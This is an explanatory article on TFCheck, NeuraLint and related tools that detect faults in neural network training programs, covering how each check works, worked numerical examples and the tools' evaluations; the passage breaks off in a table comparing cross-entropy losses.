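# TFCheck and NeuraLint: tools from Foutse Khomh's group for finding faults in deep learning programs

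## Why training programs need their own bug checks

TFCheck and NeuraLint are research tools that look for bugs in training programs, the code that defines a neural network, feeds it data and adjusts it until its outputs are good enough. Both came out of Foutse Khomh's SWAT (SoftWare Analytics and Technologies) Lab at Polytechnique Montréal. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) presented a library that checks a network's internal values during training. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) presented NeuraLint, which checks the program's source code before it runs. Houssem Ben Braiek, Khomh's student, worked on both tools, and Amin Nikanjam and Mohammad Mehdi Morovati joined for NeuraLint.

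Most methods for testing neural networks took the finished network, showed it labelled or artificially generated examples, and looked for mistakes. If there were too many, the testers added the misjudged examples to the training data and trained the network again. Ben Braiek and Khomh's work began with the objection that this cycle makes sense only if the training program is correct. If a programmer forgets to connect one layer to the rest of the network, the network may still train, but with less capacity than its designer intended, and adding more data will not connect the layer.

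Testing the finished network offers some protection, since a badly trained network usually scores badly. But a low score may only mean that the task is hard, and a network can score well even when the program that trained it has a bug. *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected 175 bugs from programs written with TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks. In four cases, the network reached the accuracy its developers wanted even though the bug was active during training, and someone found the bug by reading the code. Four is a small number, but bugs of this kind are also the least likely to be collected.

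### A small image classifier

A user of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, posted a program for sorting pictures of apples from pictures of oranges. Nikanjam and colleagues use it as their opening example, and explaining it introduces nearly all the terms needed to understand the two tools.

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first receives the pixels of a picture, and the last gives one number per fruit. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function $\varphi$:

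$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The activation function has to be non-linear. Otherwise a stack of ten layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. Three such functions matter here:

- ReLU leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero.
- The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any sum $z$ into the range from 0 to 1.
- Softmax works on a whole layer at once and turns its sums into probabilities that add up to 1, by $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the last layer computes 2 for orange and 0 for apple, softmax gives 88% and 12%.

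The early layers of the fruit program are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. The program's first layer has 224 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. A later pooling layer shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest number in every 2-by-2 block. The last layer is dense, so each of its units takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The layers pass data to one another as multi-dimensional arrays of numbers, called tensors.

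The weights start out random, so the first guesses are useless. Training improves the weights using a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a classifier the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\sum_j t_j \ln p_j$, where $t_j$ is 1 for the correct fruit and 0 for the other. If the picture shows an orange and the network gives "orange" 88%, the loss is 0.13. If the picture shows an apple, the same output gives a loss of 2.13.

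The program then calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A part of the program called the optimiser then moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the simplest version, the step is the gradient times a fixed number called the learning rate. If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weight to 0.48. A learning rate of 1 would change it to −1.50, probably far past any useful value.

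Programs do this for one batch of pictures at a time. With 1,000 pictures in batches of 50, the optimiser makes 20 updates in one pass over the data, called an epoch. Programmers choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers before training starts. These settings are called hyperparameters.

### Faults that raise no error

The fruit program ran without an error message, but its author complained of low accuracy. Nikanjam and colleagues find three things wrong with the code. The number of filters decreases from layer to layer (224, 55, 13), whereas common practice is to increase it. The filters themselves also get smaller. Finally, the program pairs softmax with binary cross-entropy, a loss function meant for independent yes-or-no outputs, when it should use the categorical version given above.

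The loss function is a good example of how hard it is to connect a fault with a symptom. Binary cross-entropy scores each output separately and takes the average:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left[t_j \ln p_j + (1-t_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

With exactly two fruits, $p_2 = 1-p_1$ and $t_2 = 1-t_1$, so every term appears twice and the expression reduces to the categorical formula. The mismatch therefore cannot have kept this program's accuracy low. It is still a misuse of the library, and with a third fruit the two formulas would give different losses and gradients.

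Other mistakes just as small stop the network from learning anything. If the programmer gives the last layer a single output but keeps softmax instead of switching to a sigmoid, the output is $e^{z}/e^{z}$, which is 1 for every picture. The program still runs to the end, but with equal numbers of apples and oranges the accuracy stays at 50%.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar real case. A programmer had a yes-or-no task in which about 69% of the answers were "no", and accuracy never rose above 69%. Changing the optimiser, the loss function and the batch size made no difference. The fault was in the line that computed the accuracy, which used the network's raw outputs instead of the sigmoid outputs.

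Poorly chosen hyperparameters can also do harm without causing a visible error. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. One reported that changing the learning rate by one or two orders of magnitude moved accuracy by as much as 10% to 15%. Another had loaded image data with its dimensions in the wrong order and could not understand how the program "even ran but it did".

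Programmers call these silent bugs. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines them as bugs that produce wrong computation or behaviour with no crash, hang or error message. In the sample of Zhang and colleagues, 112 of the 175 bugs showed up as errors, but only 82 crashed the program on every run, so a developer could miss the other 53%. Silent bugs also occur in more recent software. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the training of five recent models on three frameworks at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Their cases come from large language models and the frameworks that train them, which are very different from a fruit classifier, but in both settings the loss can keep falling while the run trains the wrong model.

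Randomness in training makes faults harder to see. The starting weights and the choice of pictures in each batch are random, and the order in which parallel processors finish their sums changes the rounding, so two runs of the same correct program produce different networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites a finding that, on a standard image benchmark, changing only the seed of the random number generator can shift test accuracy by 1.3%. Software and hardware differences also affect results. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which they alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%. This variation could easily hide a fault that lowers accuracy by one percent, and a developer who trains only once has no way to notice it.

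Crashes can also depend on chance. In one program from the 2018 collection, the loss formula could multiply zero by the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The program crashed after roughly 8,000 training steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the crash might come at step 7,900 in one run and step 8,100 in the next, so a developer who stops at 8,000 sees the bug only some of the time.

### The categories of fault

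Zhang and colleagues sorted their 175 bugs into seven groups by root cause. NeuraLint's rules fall under four of these groups, and the real-world bugs that Ben Braiek and Khomh tried TFCheck on all come from the first.

**Incorrect model parameter or structure** covers a bad setting, such as the wrong learning rate, or a wrong design, such as a missing layer. An **unaligned tensor** is an array whose shape does not fit the operation applied to it. For example, a dense layer takes one list of numbers per picture, but a programmer who forgets to flatten the feature maps passes it a stack of grids. **API misuse** means calling the functions a library offers (its API) without meeting their assumptions. **Structure inefficiency** is a design that works but performs poorly.

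The symptoms differ sharply between the groups, as the counts from Zhang and colleagues show:

| Category | Bugs | Error or crash | Poor accuracy or output | Slow | Symptom unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | 38 | 4 | 23 | 0 | 11 |
| Unaligned tensor | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| API misuse | 33 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Structure inefficiency | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

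Most of the quiet faults are in the first row. According to the same study, testing the trained network is also a poor way to find them, because the failures usually occur during training. This independently supports Ben Braiek and Khomh's starting argument.

Structure inefficiency, in the last row, meant wasted time or computing power in the 2018 study, which found three cases. Nikanjam and colleagues extend the term to designs that may lead to poor predictions, such as the shrinking filters in the fruit program. Such a design departs from recommended practice but is not an error in the way a mismatched tensor is.

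The remaining three groups were confusion about how TensorFlow orders its computations, changes between TensorFlow versions, and everything else. Version changes were the largest group of all, with 44 bugs. The NeuraLint team left these groups out because they wanted rules that did not depend on one library.

Humbatova and colleagues presented a larger catalogue at a software engineering conference in 2020, based on 1,059 items from Stack Overflow and GitHub and on their interviews. It lists 92 types of fault under five headings: the model, tensors and inputs, training, use of graphics processors, and the API. Zhang's group had a single category for incorrect parameter or structure, which this catalogue splits between the model and training headings because choosing the layers and tuning the learning rate are different tasks.

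Training is the largest category of faults, and the interviews supplied about four times as many of its cases as the websites did. Many involved the data, such as too few examples, wrong labels or missing preparation steps. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had encountered problems with training data. Such problems are hard to post as a question with a few lines of code, so a tool whose rules and tests rely on posted code will tend to miss them.

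### Running the program or reading it

Two broad ways to look for faults automatically are dynamic analysis, which runs the program and examines the values it produces, and static analysis, which examines the source code without running it. TFCheck is dynamic and NeuraLint is static.

A dynamic tool can observe the actual weights, gradients and losses. If the learning rate is too high for a particular set of pictures, the weights will jump around and the tool can report it. But the program has to run first. When a tensor of the wrong shape stops TensorFlow from building the network, there is no training to observe, and Nikanjam and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a second tool. Monitoring also slows training, which Khomh lists as a drawback of the dynamic approach in *Finding Bugs in Deep Learning Programs*, a talk on the group's later tools.

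A static tool needs no data or training time, so a programmer can use it on a half-finished program. However, it cannot use information that exists only at run time. If the fruit program takes its picture size from files on disk, the size does not appear in the code. The learning rate may be in the code, but whether 0.01 is a good value depends on the data, and the programmer has to try it to find out.

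In his doctoral thesis under Khomh, *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems*, Ben Braiek (2022) divides the work along these lines. Bugs that crash the program typically come from coding errors or API misuse, which static analysis can catch. Most silent bugs come from wrong computations or bad settings, which show up in the behaviour of the training run. This rule of thumb fits the table above, with exceptions in both directions. For example, softmax on a single output is a silent bug that is easy to see in the code.

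### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a tool of either kind finds faults. Recall is the share of known faults that the tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a set of programs contains 10 known faults, and a tool issues 8 reports, of which 6 match known faults and 2 are false alarms. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/8, or 75%.

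Precision and recall are not very informative on their own. A tool that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless. Perfect precision is possible for a tool that makes only one report, on a fault it was sure of, and misses nearly everything else. Recall also depends on who compiled the list of known faults. If one of the two supposed false alarms turns out to be a real fault that nobody had noticed, precision rises to 7 out of 8, but recall against the original list stays at 60%.

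## TFCheck: checking a network while it trains

People who train neural networks have rules of thumb for recognising a run that has gone wrong, which they mostly apply by looking at plots. TFCheck automates this. Ben Braiek and Khomh wrote thirteen checks, which they call verification routines, and sorted them into three groups. These cover the network's parameters (its weights and biases), the outputs of its activation functions, and the optimisation (the loss and the gradients).

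### Parameters

The simplest routine looks for parameters that never change. TFCheck stores each layer's weights and biases before a training step and compares them with the values after it. If a layer's values have not changed, the programmer has probably forgotten to connect it.

Another routine checks the initial weights. If all the neurons in a layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same output and receive the same gradient. They therefore stay identical throughout training, and a layer of 100 neurons can compute no more than a layer of one. TFCheck computes the variance of the weights and warns if it is close to zero.

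Weights can also grow until they exceed the largest number the computer can represent, usually because the learning rate or the starting values are too high. TFCheck compares the upper quartile of the weights (the value that three quarters of them lie below) with a threshold. If the check works exactly as described, it would miss weights heading toward minus infinity, because large negative numbers do not raise the upper quartile.

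The most precise check in this group concerns the size of the steps. Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher, suggested that an update should be something like 1% of the size of the parameter, not 50% or 0.001%. TFCheck allows a generous margin around that figure:

$$-4 < \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{mean}\,|\text{updates}|}{\text{mean}\,|\text{parameters}|}\right) < -1$$

In other words, the average update has to be between 0.01% and 10% of the average parameter. Suppose a layer's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. A mean update of 0.0005 gives a ratio of 0.01 and a logarithm of −2, which is Bottou's figure. An update of 0.02 gives about −0.4, which is too fast because the layer will mostly fit the latest batch. An update of 0.0000005 gives −5, and the layer has practically stopped learning. Because the test uses a ratio, the same limits can work for layers with very different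 weights. TFCheck tests each layer separately, so a warning also identifies the layer with the problem.

### Activations

Each activation function has a known range of outputs. For tanh, the range is −1 to 1. A value outside the range means that the programmer implemented the function incorrectly or applied the wrong one. Checking outputs against this range is mainly useful for activation functions written from scratch.

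Saturation is harder to see. For large positive or negative sums the sigmoid is almost flat, so changing the weights hardly changes the output, and the neuron stops learning. TFCheck measures this with a formula by Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht. It keeps a neuron's recent outputs, rescales them to run from −1 to 1, sorts them into ten bins of equal width and computes

$$\rho = \frac{n_1|m_1| + n_2|m_2| + \dots + n_{10}|m_{10}|}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{10}}$$

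where $m_1$ is the average of the rescaled outputs in the first bin, $n_1$ is how many there are, and so on for the other bins. Evenly spread outputs give about 0.5, and a value near 1 means that the neuron is nearly always at one of its extremes. If eight of a sigmoid neuron's last ten outputs were 0.99 and two were 0.5, the rescaled values are 0.98 and 0, and $\rho$ is 0.78.

ReLU has no upper limit, but it is flat for negative sums. If a neuron's sum is negative for every picture, its output and gradient are zero, and its weights stop changing. A high learning rate or a large negative bias can cause this problem, which practitioners call a dead ReLU. TFCheck marks a neuron as dead if almost all its stored outputs are zero. It warns when the share of dead neurons in a layer passes a threshold, and does the same for saturated neurons.

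### Loss and gradients

Before a long run, a programmer can test the network on a few examples per class, which any working network should be able to memorise. In TFCheck's version of this test, the programmer turns off regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage memorising), and the loss should fall to zero. If it does not, there is probably a bug or a bad setting, and no point in training for days. With regularisation on, a loss of zero is suspicious, because the network is memorising the examples despite the regularisation.

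Three routines follow the loss during training. TFCheck divides the current loss by the previous one to find a stalled or fluctuating loss. For example, losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 give ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. Ratios close to 1 mean the loss has stalled. Ratios that keep switching between above and below 1 mean it is fluctuating, often because the learning rate is too high or the batches are too small. In the check for a stalled loss, Ben Braiek and Khomh require the ratio to stay above a threshold. This looks like a mistake, because a quickly falling loss has a low ratio and would fail the check. TFCheck finds a diverging loss by dividing the current loss by the lowest loss so far.

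The last routine checks for gradients that vanish or explode. The program computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, multiplying at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. The slope of the sigmoid $\varphi$ is $\varphi(z)(1-\varphi(z))$, which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of ten sigmoid neurons, one per layer, with every weight equal to 1, the program multiplies the gradient by nine such slopes between the tenth layer and the first. This shrinks the gradient to at most $0.25^9$ of its size, about 0.000004, so the first layers hardly learn. Large weights can instead make the gradient grow at every layer.

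Ben Braiek and Khomh's own example draws the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and treats them as lying between −1 and 1. About a third of such weights would fall outside that range, and a real layer adds up gradients from many neurons, so a deep sigmoid network does not have to suffer from vanishing gradients. It is better to measure them, and TFCheck does so with

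$$\min < \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{mean}\,|\text{gradients in the first hidden layer}|}{\text{mean}\,|\text{gradients in the last hidden layer}|}\right) < \max$$

The chain of ten neurons gives −5.4 at best. The user has to choose the two limits.

### How TFCheck attaches to a program

TFCheck depends on how TensorFlow 1 runs a program. The program first builds a graph of all its operations and then opens a session, which executes the graph. Each training step is a call to `session.run()`. Programmers can attach pieces of code called hooks to a session, and these run just before and after each call. TFCheck's hooks read the parameters, activations and gradients at these points and apply the routines. They also keep copies of recent values, because activations and gradients disappear after each call and the optimiser overwrites the weights.

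TFCheck lets the training step run without interruption. Ben Braiek and Khomh rejected TensorFlow's own debugger because it handles every operation in the graph separately, which causes a huge slowdown.

Before training starts, a setup function fixes the random seeds of TensorFlow, Python and the numerical library NumPy, so every run begins with the same weights and draws the same batches. Small rounding differences between parallel processors remain. The user can remove them by switching parallel processing off, but this slows training considerably.

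When a check fails, TFCheck either logs a warning or stops the run, depending on the configuration. In his master's thesis, *Towards Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Ben Braiek suggests stopping for clear signs of a bug, such as untrained parameters or activations out of range. Saturated or dead neurons may only reflect a poor setting, so TFCheck can log the layer's name and the number of neurons affected, then let the user decide whether to stop.

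Ben Braiek and Khomh do not link to TFCheck's code in their paper, and the tool as they describe it would need rewriting to check newer TensorFlow programs. TensorFlow 2, which Google released in September 2019, executes operations immediately by default and keeps sessions only for older programs. A training program in the newer style has no `session.run()` calls for TFCheck's hooks to attach to.

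### Fifteen faulty programs

Ben Braiek and Khomh tried TFCheck on 15 faulty programs, and it gave at least one warning on each. Four were real programs from the 2018 collection of TensorFlow bugs, with names that start with IPS, for "incorrect model parameter or structure". Seven were mutants (copies of a working program with one fault inserted on purpose) that another research group had generated automatically. Ben Braiek and Khomh wrote the other four.

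| Program | Fault, according to Ben Braiek and Khomh | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-4 | Unsuitable loss function | Updates too small, loss not decreasing |
| IPS-5 | Inefficient optimisation | Updates too large, exploding gradients |
| IPS-15 | Poor starting weights | Identical weights, diverging weights |
| IPS-17 | High learning rate | Updates too large, diverging loss |
| Mutant 29 | Wrong loss function | Zero loss |
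| Mutants 30, 31, 32 | Wrong regularisation term | Updates too large, fluctuating loss |
| Mutants 43, 44, 45 | Wrong schedule of learning rates | Unstable updates, vanishing gradients |
| Synthetic 1 | Ten layers of sigmoid neurons | Saturated neurons |
| Synthetic 2 | Huge negative biases | Dead neurons |
| Synthetic 3 | Disconnected layers | Untrained parameters |
| Synthetic 4 | Missing activation function | Activations out of range |

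Mutant 29 has a changed arithmetic operator in its loss formula. The loss fell to zero, and TFCheck gave a warning. With more training, the loss would have become negative, which makes no sense for a measure of error. The zero-loss routine is meant to detect memorising, so the warning describes the wrong problem, but it would still lead a programmer to look at the loss.

IPS-15 is less clear. TFCheck reported identical starting weights at the first step and, later, weights with huge values. Ben Braiek and Khomh blamed the constant starting weights, while Stack Overflow users had recommended cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.0005. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) tested the program again with a newer tool and gave a third explanation, that nobody had scaled the input data to a small range. The newer tool did not report identical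 weights. TFCheck therefore correctly detected that the run was going wrong, but quite possibly misidentified the reason.

TFCheck's result of fifteen out of fifteen also does not measure how often it detects faults in general. Ben Braiek and Khomh do not explain how they chose the four real programs, and in 2022 they found ten usable ones among the Stack Overflow programs in the same collection. The seven mutants contain only three kinds of fault. The synthetic programs imitate the problems that the routines look for, so detecting them mostly shows that the routines work as intended. The test included no correct program, so the results would be the same if TFCheck gave warnings about every program.

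The paper doesn't compare TFCheck with another tool either. Most of the routines rely on manually set thresholds, and the paper gives almost no values for them except in the update test.

### TheDeepChecker

TheDeepChecker, the newer tool from 2022, keeps TFCheck's routines, which Khomh lists in his slides as its verification rules, and adds checks before and after the monitored training.

Before training, TheDeepChecker checks whether the inputs are on a sensible scale, the classes are roughly balanced and the starting weights have the recommended spread for their activation function. It also compares the first loss with the value theory predicts. An untrained classifier should give each of $L$ classes a probability of about $1/L$, so the cross-entropy should start near $\ln L$, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. If doubling the batch size doubles the loss, the program is summing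 the losses instead of averaging them.

TheDeepChecker then trains on a single batch, by default for at most 200 steps, and applies its monitoring routines every ten steps. Finally, it trains on the full data to look for faults that one batch cannot reveal. For example, if a bug in the shuffling code mismatches pictures and labels, the loss on the first batch of each epoch fails to improve from one epoch to the next.

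People still choose the thresholds in TheDeepChecker, but Ben Braiek and Khomh made several of its checks less dependent on them. A quantity now counts as diverging if it at least doubles at every step for several steps, whatever its size. The tool also checks whether a problem persists before reporting it, and its message includes the measured value and the threshold so users can dismiss borderline cases. Ben Braiek and Khomh also replaced two weak formulas. The check for diverging weights now uses their average absolute value, and the check for a stalled loss requires a fall of at least 5% between consecutive values.

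To measure TheDeepChecker's precision and recall, Ben Braiek and Khomh inserted known faults into three working programs, one that predicts the fuel efficiency of cars and two that classify images. For coding mistakes, precision was 90% and recall 96.4%. For bad settings, they were 77% and 83.3%. These figures count individual warnings, and warnings about general signs of trouble, such as a slowly decreasing loss, raise recall. Ben Braiek and Khomh also state a stricter rule, which counts a fault as found only if TheDeepChecker gives a warning specific to it. By this rule, it found the coding mistake in 23 of 26 programs (88%). All of the programs contained a fault, so the precision figures do not show how often TheDeepChecker would give warnings about a program with no faults.

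The 2022 study compared TheDeepChecker with SageMaker Debugger, part of Amazon's cloud service for machine learning, which saves values from the training run at intervals and applies built-in rules to them. On 20 real faulty programs, ten from Stack Overflow and ten from GitHub, TheDeepChecker gave a relevant warning for 15 (75%) and SageMaker Debugger for 12 (60%). A lead of three programs is small, especially since Ben Braiek and Khomh themselves decided which warnings were relevant. They could not count false alarms because a real program may contain faults that nobody has recorded.

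One of the 20 programs had the accuracy bug described earlier, which used raw outputs instead of sigmoid outputs. SageMaker Debugger reported only problems with the weights. TheDeepChecker reported that accuracy and loss were not moving together, which points to the faulty line much more directly.

Ben Braiek and Khomh also gave the ten Stack Overflow programs to two engineers with three years of TensorFlow experience and asked them to follow only TheDeepChecker's messages. The engineers fixed 93% of the bugs, though nobody tried the same task without the tool. They failed on two programs whose loss became undefined when zero was multiplied by the logarithm of zero, which TheDeepChecker reported only as a diverging loss. For IPS-17, the Stack Overflow advice was to lower the learning rate, and TFCheck's test had also attributed the problem to a high learning rate. Both engineers instead scaled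 the inputs and then raised the learning rate.

This monitoring made training steps about ten times slower on average, which is tolerable for 200 steps on one batch but not for a run that takes weeks.

### TrainCheck

TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented in *Training with Confidence* (2025), does not require handwritten checks. Their main example is an error in the training of BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 graphics processors in 2022.

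A model of this size does not fit on one processor, so the software splits most layers across several. It copies some small layers to every processor, and these copies must stay identical. A bug in DeepSpeed, the training library, capped the gradients of these layers on the first processor only, so the copies diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers discovered the error after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed more than a week to deal with it. TFCheck's update test would probably have passed every copy, because each one was learning at a reasonable speed.

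TrainCheck infers its rules from programs that work, such as official tutorials. It records function calls and the state of the model and optimiser during short runs, then generates candidate rules from a set of templates. A template may require two values to be equal or functions to run in a certain order. TrainCheck tests each candidate on the recordings and searches for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule. For the BLOOM error, the rule is that a parameter has the same value on different processors if the software has copied it rather than split it. A run on two processors was enough to infer this.

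Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Detectors that watched only signals such as loss and accuracy together found two. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs in widely used training libraries.

Unlike the TFCheck study, this one measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck inferred its rules from five or six programs. But in one debugging session with rules from a single tutorial, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, 48 of them irrelevant. With 100 rules active, the slowdown ranged from nothing to 63% across nine programs, and the worst cases were toy programs whose steps take very little time.

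TrainCheck saves space by storing a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of its values. The fingerprints can be used to check whether two tensors are equal, but not how far apart they are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits TrainCheck's ability to detect instability from badly chosen hyperparameters. TFCheck's update test is still the better check when, for example, a high learning rate makes the weights change by 40% at every step.

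## NeuraLint: checking the code before it runs

TFCheck cannot help with a program that crashes before training starts, for example because of a mismatched tensor. Nikanjam and colleagues created NeuraLint for these cases. It turns the source code into a graph of the network and its training settings, then checks the graph against 23 rules.

### From code to graph

The graph has to fit a meta-model, a general description of the parts a training program can have and how they connect. In NeuraLint's meta-model, every program has an architecture, a learner and data. The architecture is a chain of layers that starts with the input layer, and an edge named "next" leads from each layer to the one after it. Each layer has properties such as its type and size, and activation functions have their own places in the chain. The learner consists of the loss, the optimiser, the hyperparameters and a measure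 of performance such as accuracy. The data includes the labels (the right answers) and information about shuffling and batches. The chain ends at the labels, because the loss compares the network's outputs with them.

The fruit classifier from Stack Overflow (post 44322611) shows how NeuraLint builds such a graph. Its author wrote it with Keras, a library that simplifies the definition of neural networks. A parser first turns the code into an abstract syntax tree, in which each statement is a node and its parts, such as a function's arguments, are branches. NeuraLint then goes through the program line by line:

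- If a line assigns a value to a variable, NeuraLint stores the name and value in a dictionary.
- If a line adds a layer, NeuraLint adds a node. The line `model.add(Conv2D(224, (11, 11), ...))` becomes a convolutional layer with 224 filters, each 11 by 11.
- The line that begins `model.compile` names the loss function and the optimiser, and both become nodes.

When a layer's description contains a variable, NeuraLint looks up the variable in the dictionary. The last layer of the fruit program has `num_classes` units, and the code defines this variable as the number of columns in the array of labels. That number comes from the data, so it can't be determined from the statements alone, but a comment by the programmer gives it as 2.

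NeuraLint also calculates tensor shapes that the code leaves implicit. After processing the last line of code, it checks that the shapes agree from layer to layer and corrects the graph where necessary.

NeuraLint then passes the graph to GROOVE, a general-purpose tool from the University of Twente that repeatedly applies transformation rules to a starting graph. NeuraLint's rules first test whether the input, hidden and output layers form a connected chain. They then proceed from the first layer to the last, adding a fault code at each violation. When no more rules apply, GROOVE returns the marked graph, and NeuraLint converts the codes into a report listing the problems for each component.

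NeuraLint took about two seconds per program in tests by Nikanjam and colleagues, and GROOVE accounted for 99.7% of that time. Checking took 1.8 seconds for a network with 6 layers and 3.1 seconds for one with 38.

### A rule as a graph transformation

A graph transformation has three parts. The left-hand side is a pattern the graph must contain, and the negative application condition is a pattern it must not contain. The right-hand side describes what the matching part of the graph should look like afterwards. To apply a transformation, GROOVE finds a match for the left-hand side and checks that the forbidden pattern is absent. It then deletes whatever appears only on the left-hand side and adds whatever appears only on the right-hand side.

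Rule 4 prohibits redundant activation functions. If a programmer applies ReLU and then a sigmoid to the same sums, the sigmoid receives no negative numbers. Its output is then never below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier that ended this way could never give a confident "no".

The left-hand side of Rule 4 is a dense or convolutional layer with two activation functions further along the chain. This pattern alone would match almost any network. In the chain dense → ReLU → dense → sigmoid, for example, both activation functions come after the first dense layer, but there is nothing wrong with the design. The rule therefore has a negative application condition, which excludes matches with another dense or convolutional layer on the path to the activation functions. The second dense layer violates this condition, so the transformation does not apply.

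In the chain dense → ReLU → sigmoid, no such layer prevents a match. The right-hand side keeps the whole pattern and adds a "Faults" node with the code for Rule 4, which GROOVE attaches to the dense layer. The transformation applies only when the program breaks the rule. NeuraLint's other rules work the same way, although some need several transformations.

### The 23 rules

Nikanjam and colleagues drew the rules from collections of faulty programs, research papers on bugs and network design, and the official tutorials of deep learning libraries. They also studied how people fixed the faulty programs. The rules fall into four of the categories that Zhang and colleagues used for TensorFlow bugs.

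Rules 1 to 5 cover incorrect parameters and structure. Rule 1 forbids giving all the starting weights the same value. TFCheck looks for this fault in the weights themselves, whereas NeuraLint looks for it in the code that sets them. Rule 5 requires a classifier to turn its final sums into probabilities, using a sigmoid for a single output and softmax for several. It therefore covers the silent bug in which softmax is applied to a single output and always returns 1. Rule 3 requires a non-linear activation function after every dense or convolutional layer. This wording is too broad, because a network that predicts a quantity such as fuel efficiency normally has no activation function on its last layer.

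Rules 6 to 9 are about tensor shapes. Rule 6 checks that each layer receives a tensor with the right number of dimensions, which detects when a programmer forgot to flatten the feature maps before a dense layer. Rule 7 checks that a filter or pooling window is no larger than its input. For example, a layer of 5-by-5 filters without padding reduces a 28-by-28-pixel picture to 24 by 24, and 2-by-2 pooling reduces that to 12 by 12. Another such pair of layers leaves 4 by 4, which is too small for a third layer of 5-by-5 filters. Rule 9 checks that a reshaping step doesn't mix examples. If a batch has 50 pictures with 4 numbers each, reshaping it to 25 rows of 8 keeps all 200 numbers but merges the pictures in pairs.

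Rules 10 to 14 cover API misuse. Rule 12 requires the program to initialise its parameters exactly once, which TensorFlow 1 left to the programmer. Rule 13 requires the program to clear the old gradients after each step. This is mainly a concern in PyTorch, which NeuraLint cannot yet read.

Rule 10 checks that the loss function suits the output of the last layer. Some versions of cross-entropy take probabilities, and others take the raw sums and apply softmax themselves. If the programmer passes softmax outputs to a version that takes raw sums, softmax is applied twice. Sums of 2 and 0 should give 88% and 12%, but the second softmax turns these into 68% and 32%. Even if the first softmax gives the correct class 100%, the second lowers it to 73%, so the loss can never fall below 0.31.

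The remaining nine rules, 15 to 23, concern inefficient structure. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, to discourage memorising. Under Rule 15, it should come after max-pooling, because pooling keeps only the largest number in each block and dropping any of the others would have no effect. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance in the current batch. Under Rule 16, the layer before it should have no bias, because subtracting the mean cancels the bias. For example, outputs of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2, and subtracting it gives −1 and 1. With a bias of 5, the outputs are 6 and 8 and the mean is 7, which again gives −1 and 1.

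NeuraLint reports violations of all 23 rules, but some violations are much more serious than others. A program that breaks Rule 6 or 7 usually crashes. In NeuraLint's tests, all five Stack Overflow programs that were missing a flattening layer had crashed. NeuraLint's report is still useful after a crash, because libraries work out many shapes automatically and the error message may point to a line far from the mistake.

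Rules 19 to 21 are design advice for programs that run. They recommend max-pooling over other ways of shrinking feature maps (Rule 19), more filters in later layers (Rule 20) and filter sizes that stay the same or grow (Rule 21). Nikanjam and colleagues based this advice largely on networks that had classified images well. Breaking one of these rules may or may not reduce accuracy, and reading the code is not enough to find out.

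The team estimates that NeuraLint's rules cover the types of fault in 51.7% of the faulty programs in the catalogue by Humbatova and colleagues. This is closer to an upper limit than to a detection rate, since NeuraLint does not have a rule for every fault of each type. The estimate also counts only programs from websites, leaving out the interviews that supplied most of the catalogue's training faults. Many of those faults were data problems that NeuraLint cannot detect.

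### The fruit classifier again

NeuraLint reported violations of Rules 10, 20 and 21 in the fruit program: softmax with binary cross-entropy, decreasing filter counts and decreasing filter sizes.

The loss function is the easiest of these to check. The program's labels are one-hot (1 for the correct class and 0 for every other). Keras' reference page *Probabilistic losses* recommends categorical cross-entropy for such labels, so the program's binary cross-entropy departs from the intended use. With two classes, however, the two losses are equal. In the page's example, where the predictions are 0.6 and 0.4 and the second class is correct, both are −ln 0.4, or 0.916.

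The results differ once there are three classes. In each row below, the first class is correct:

| Predictions | Binary cross-entropy (averaged) | Categorical cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
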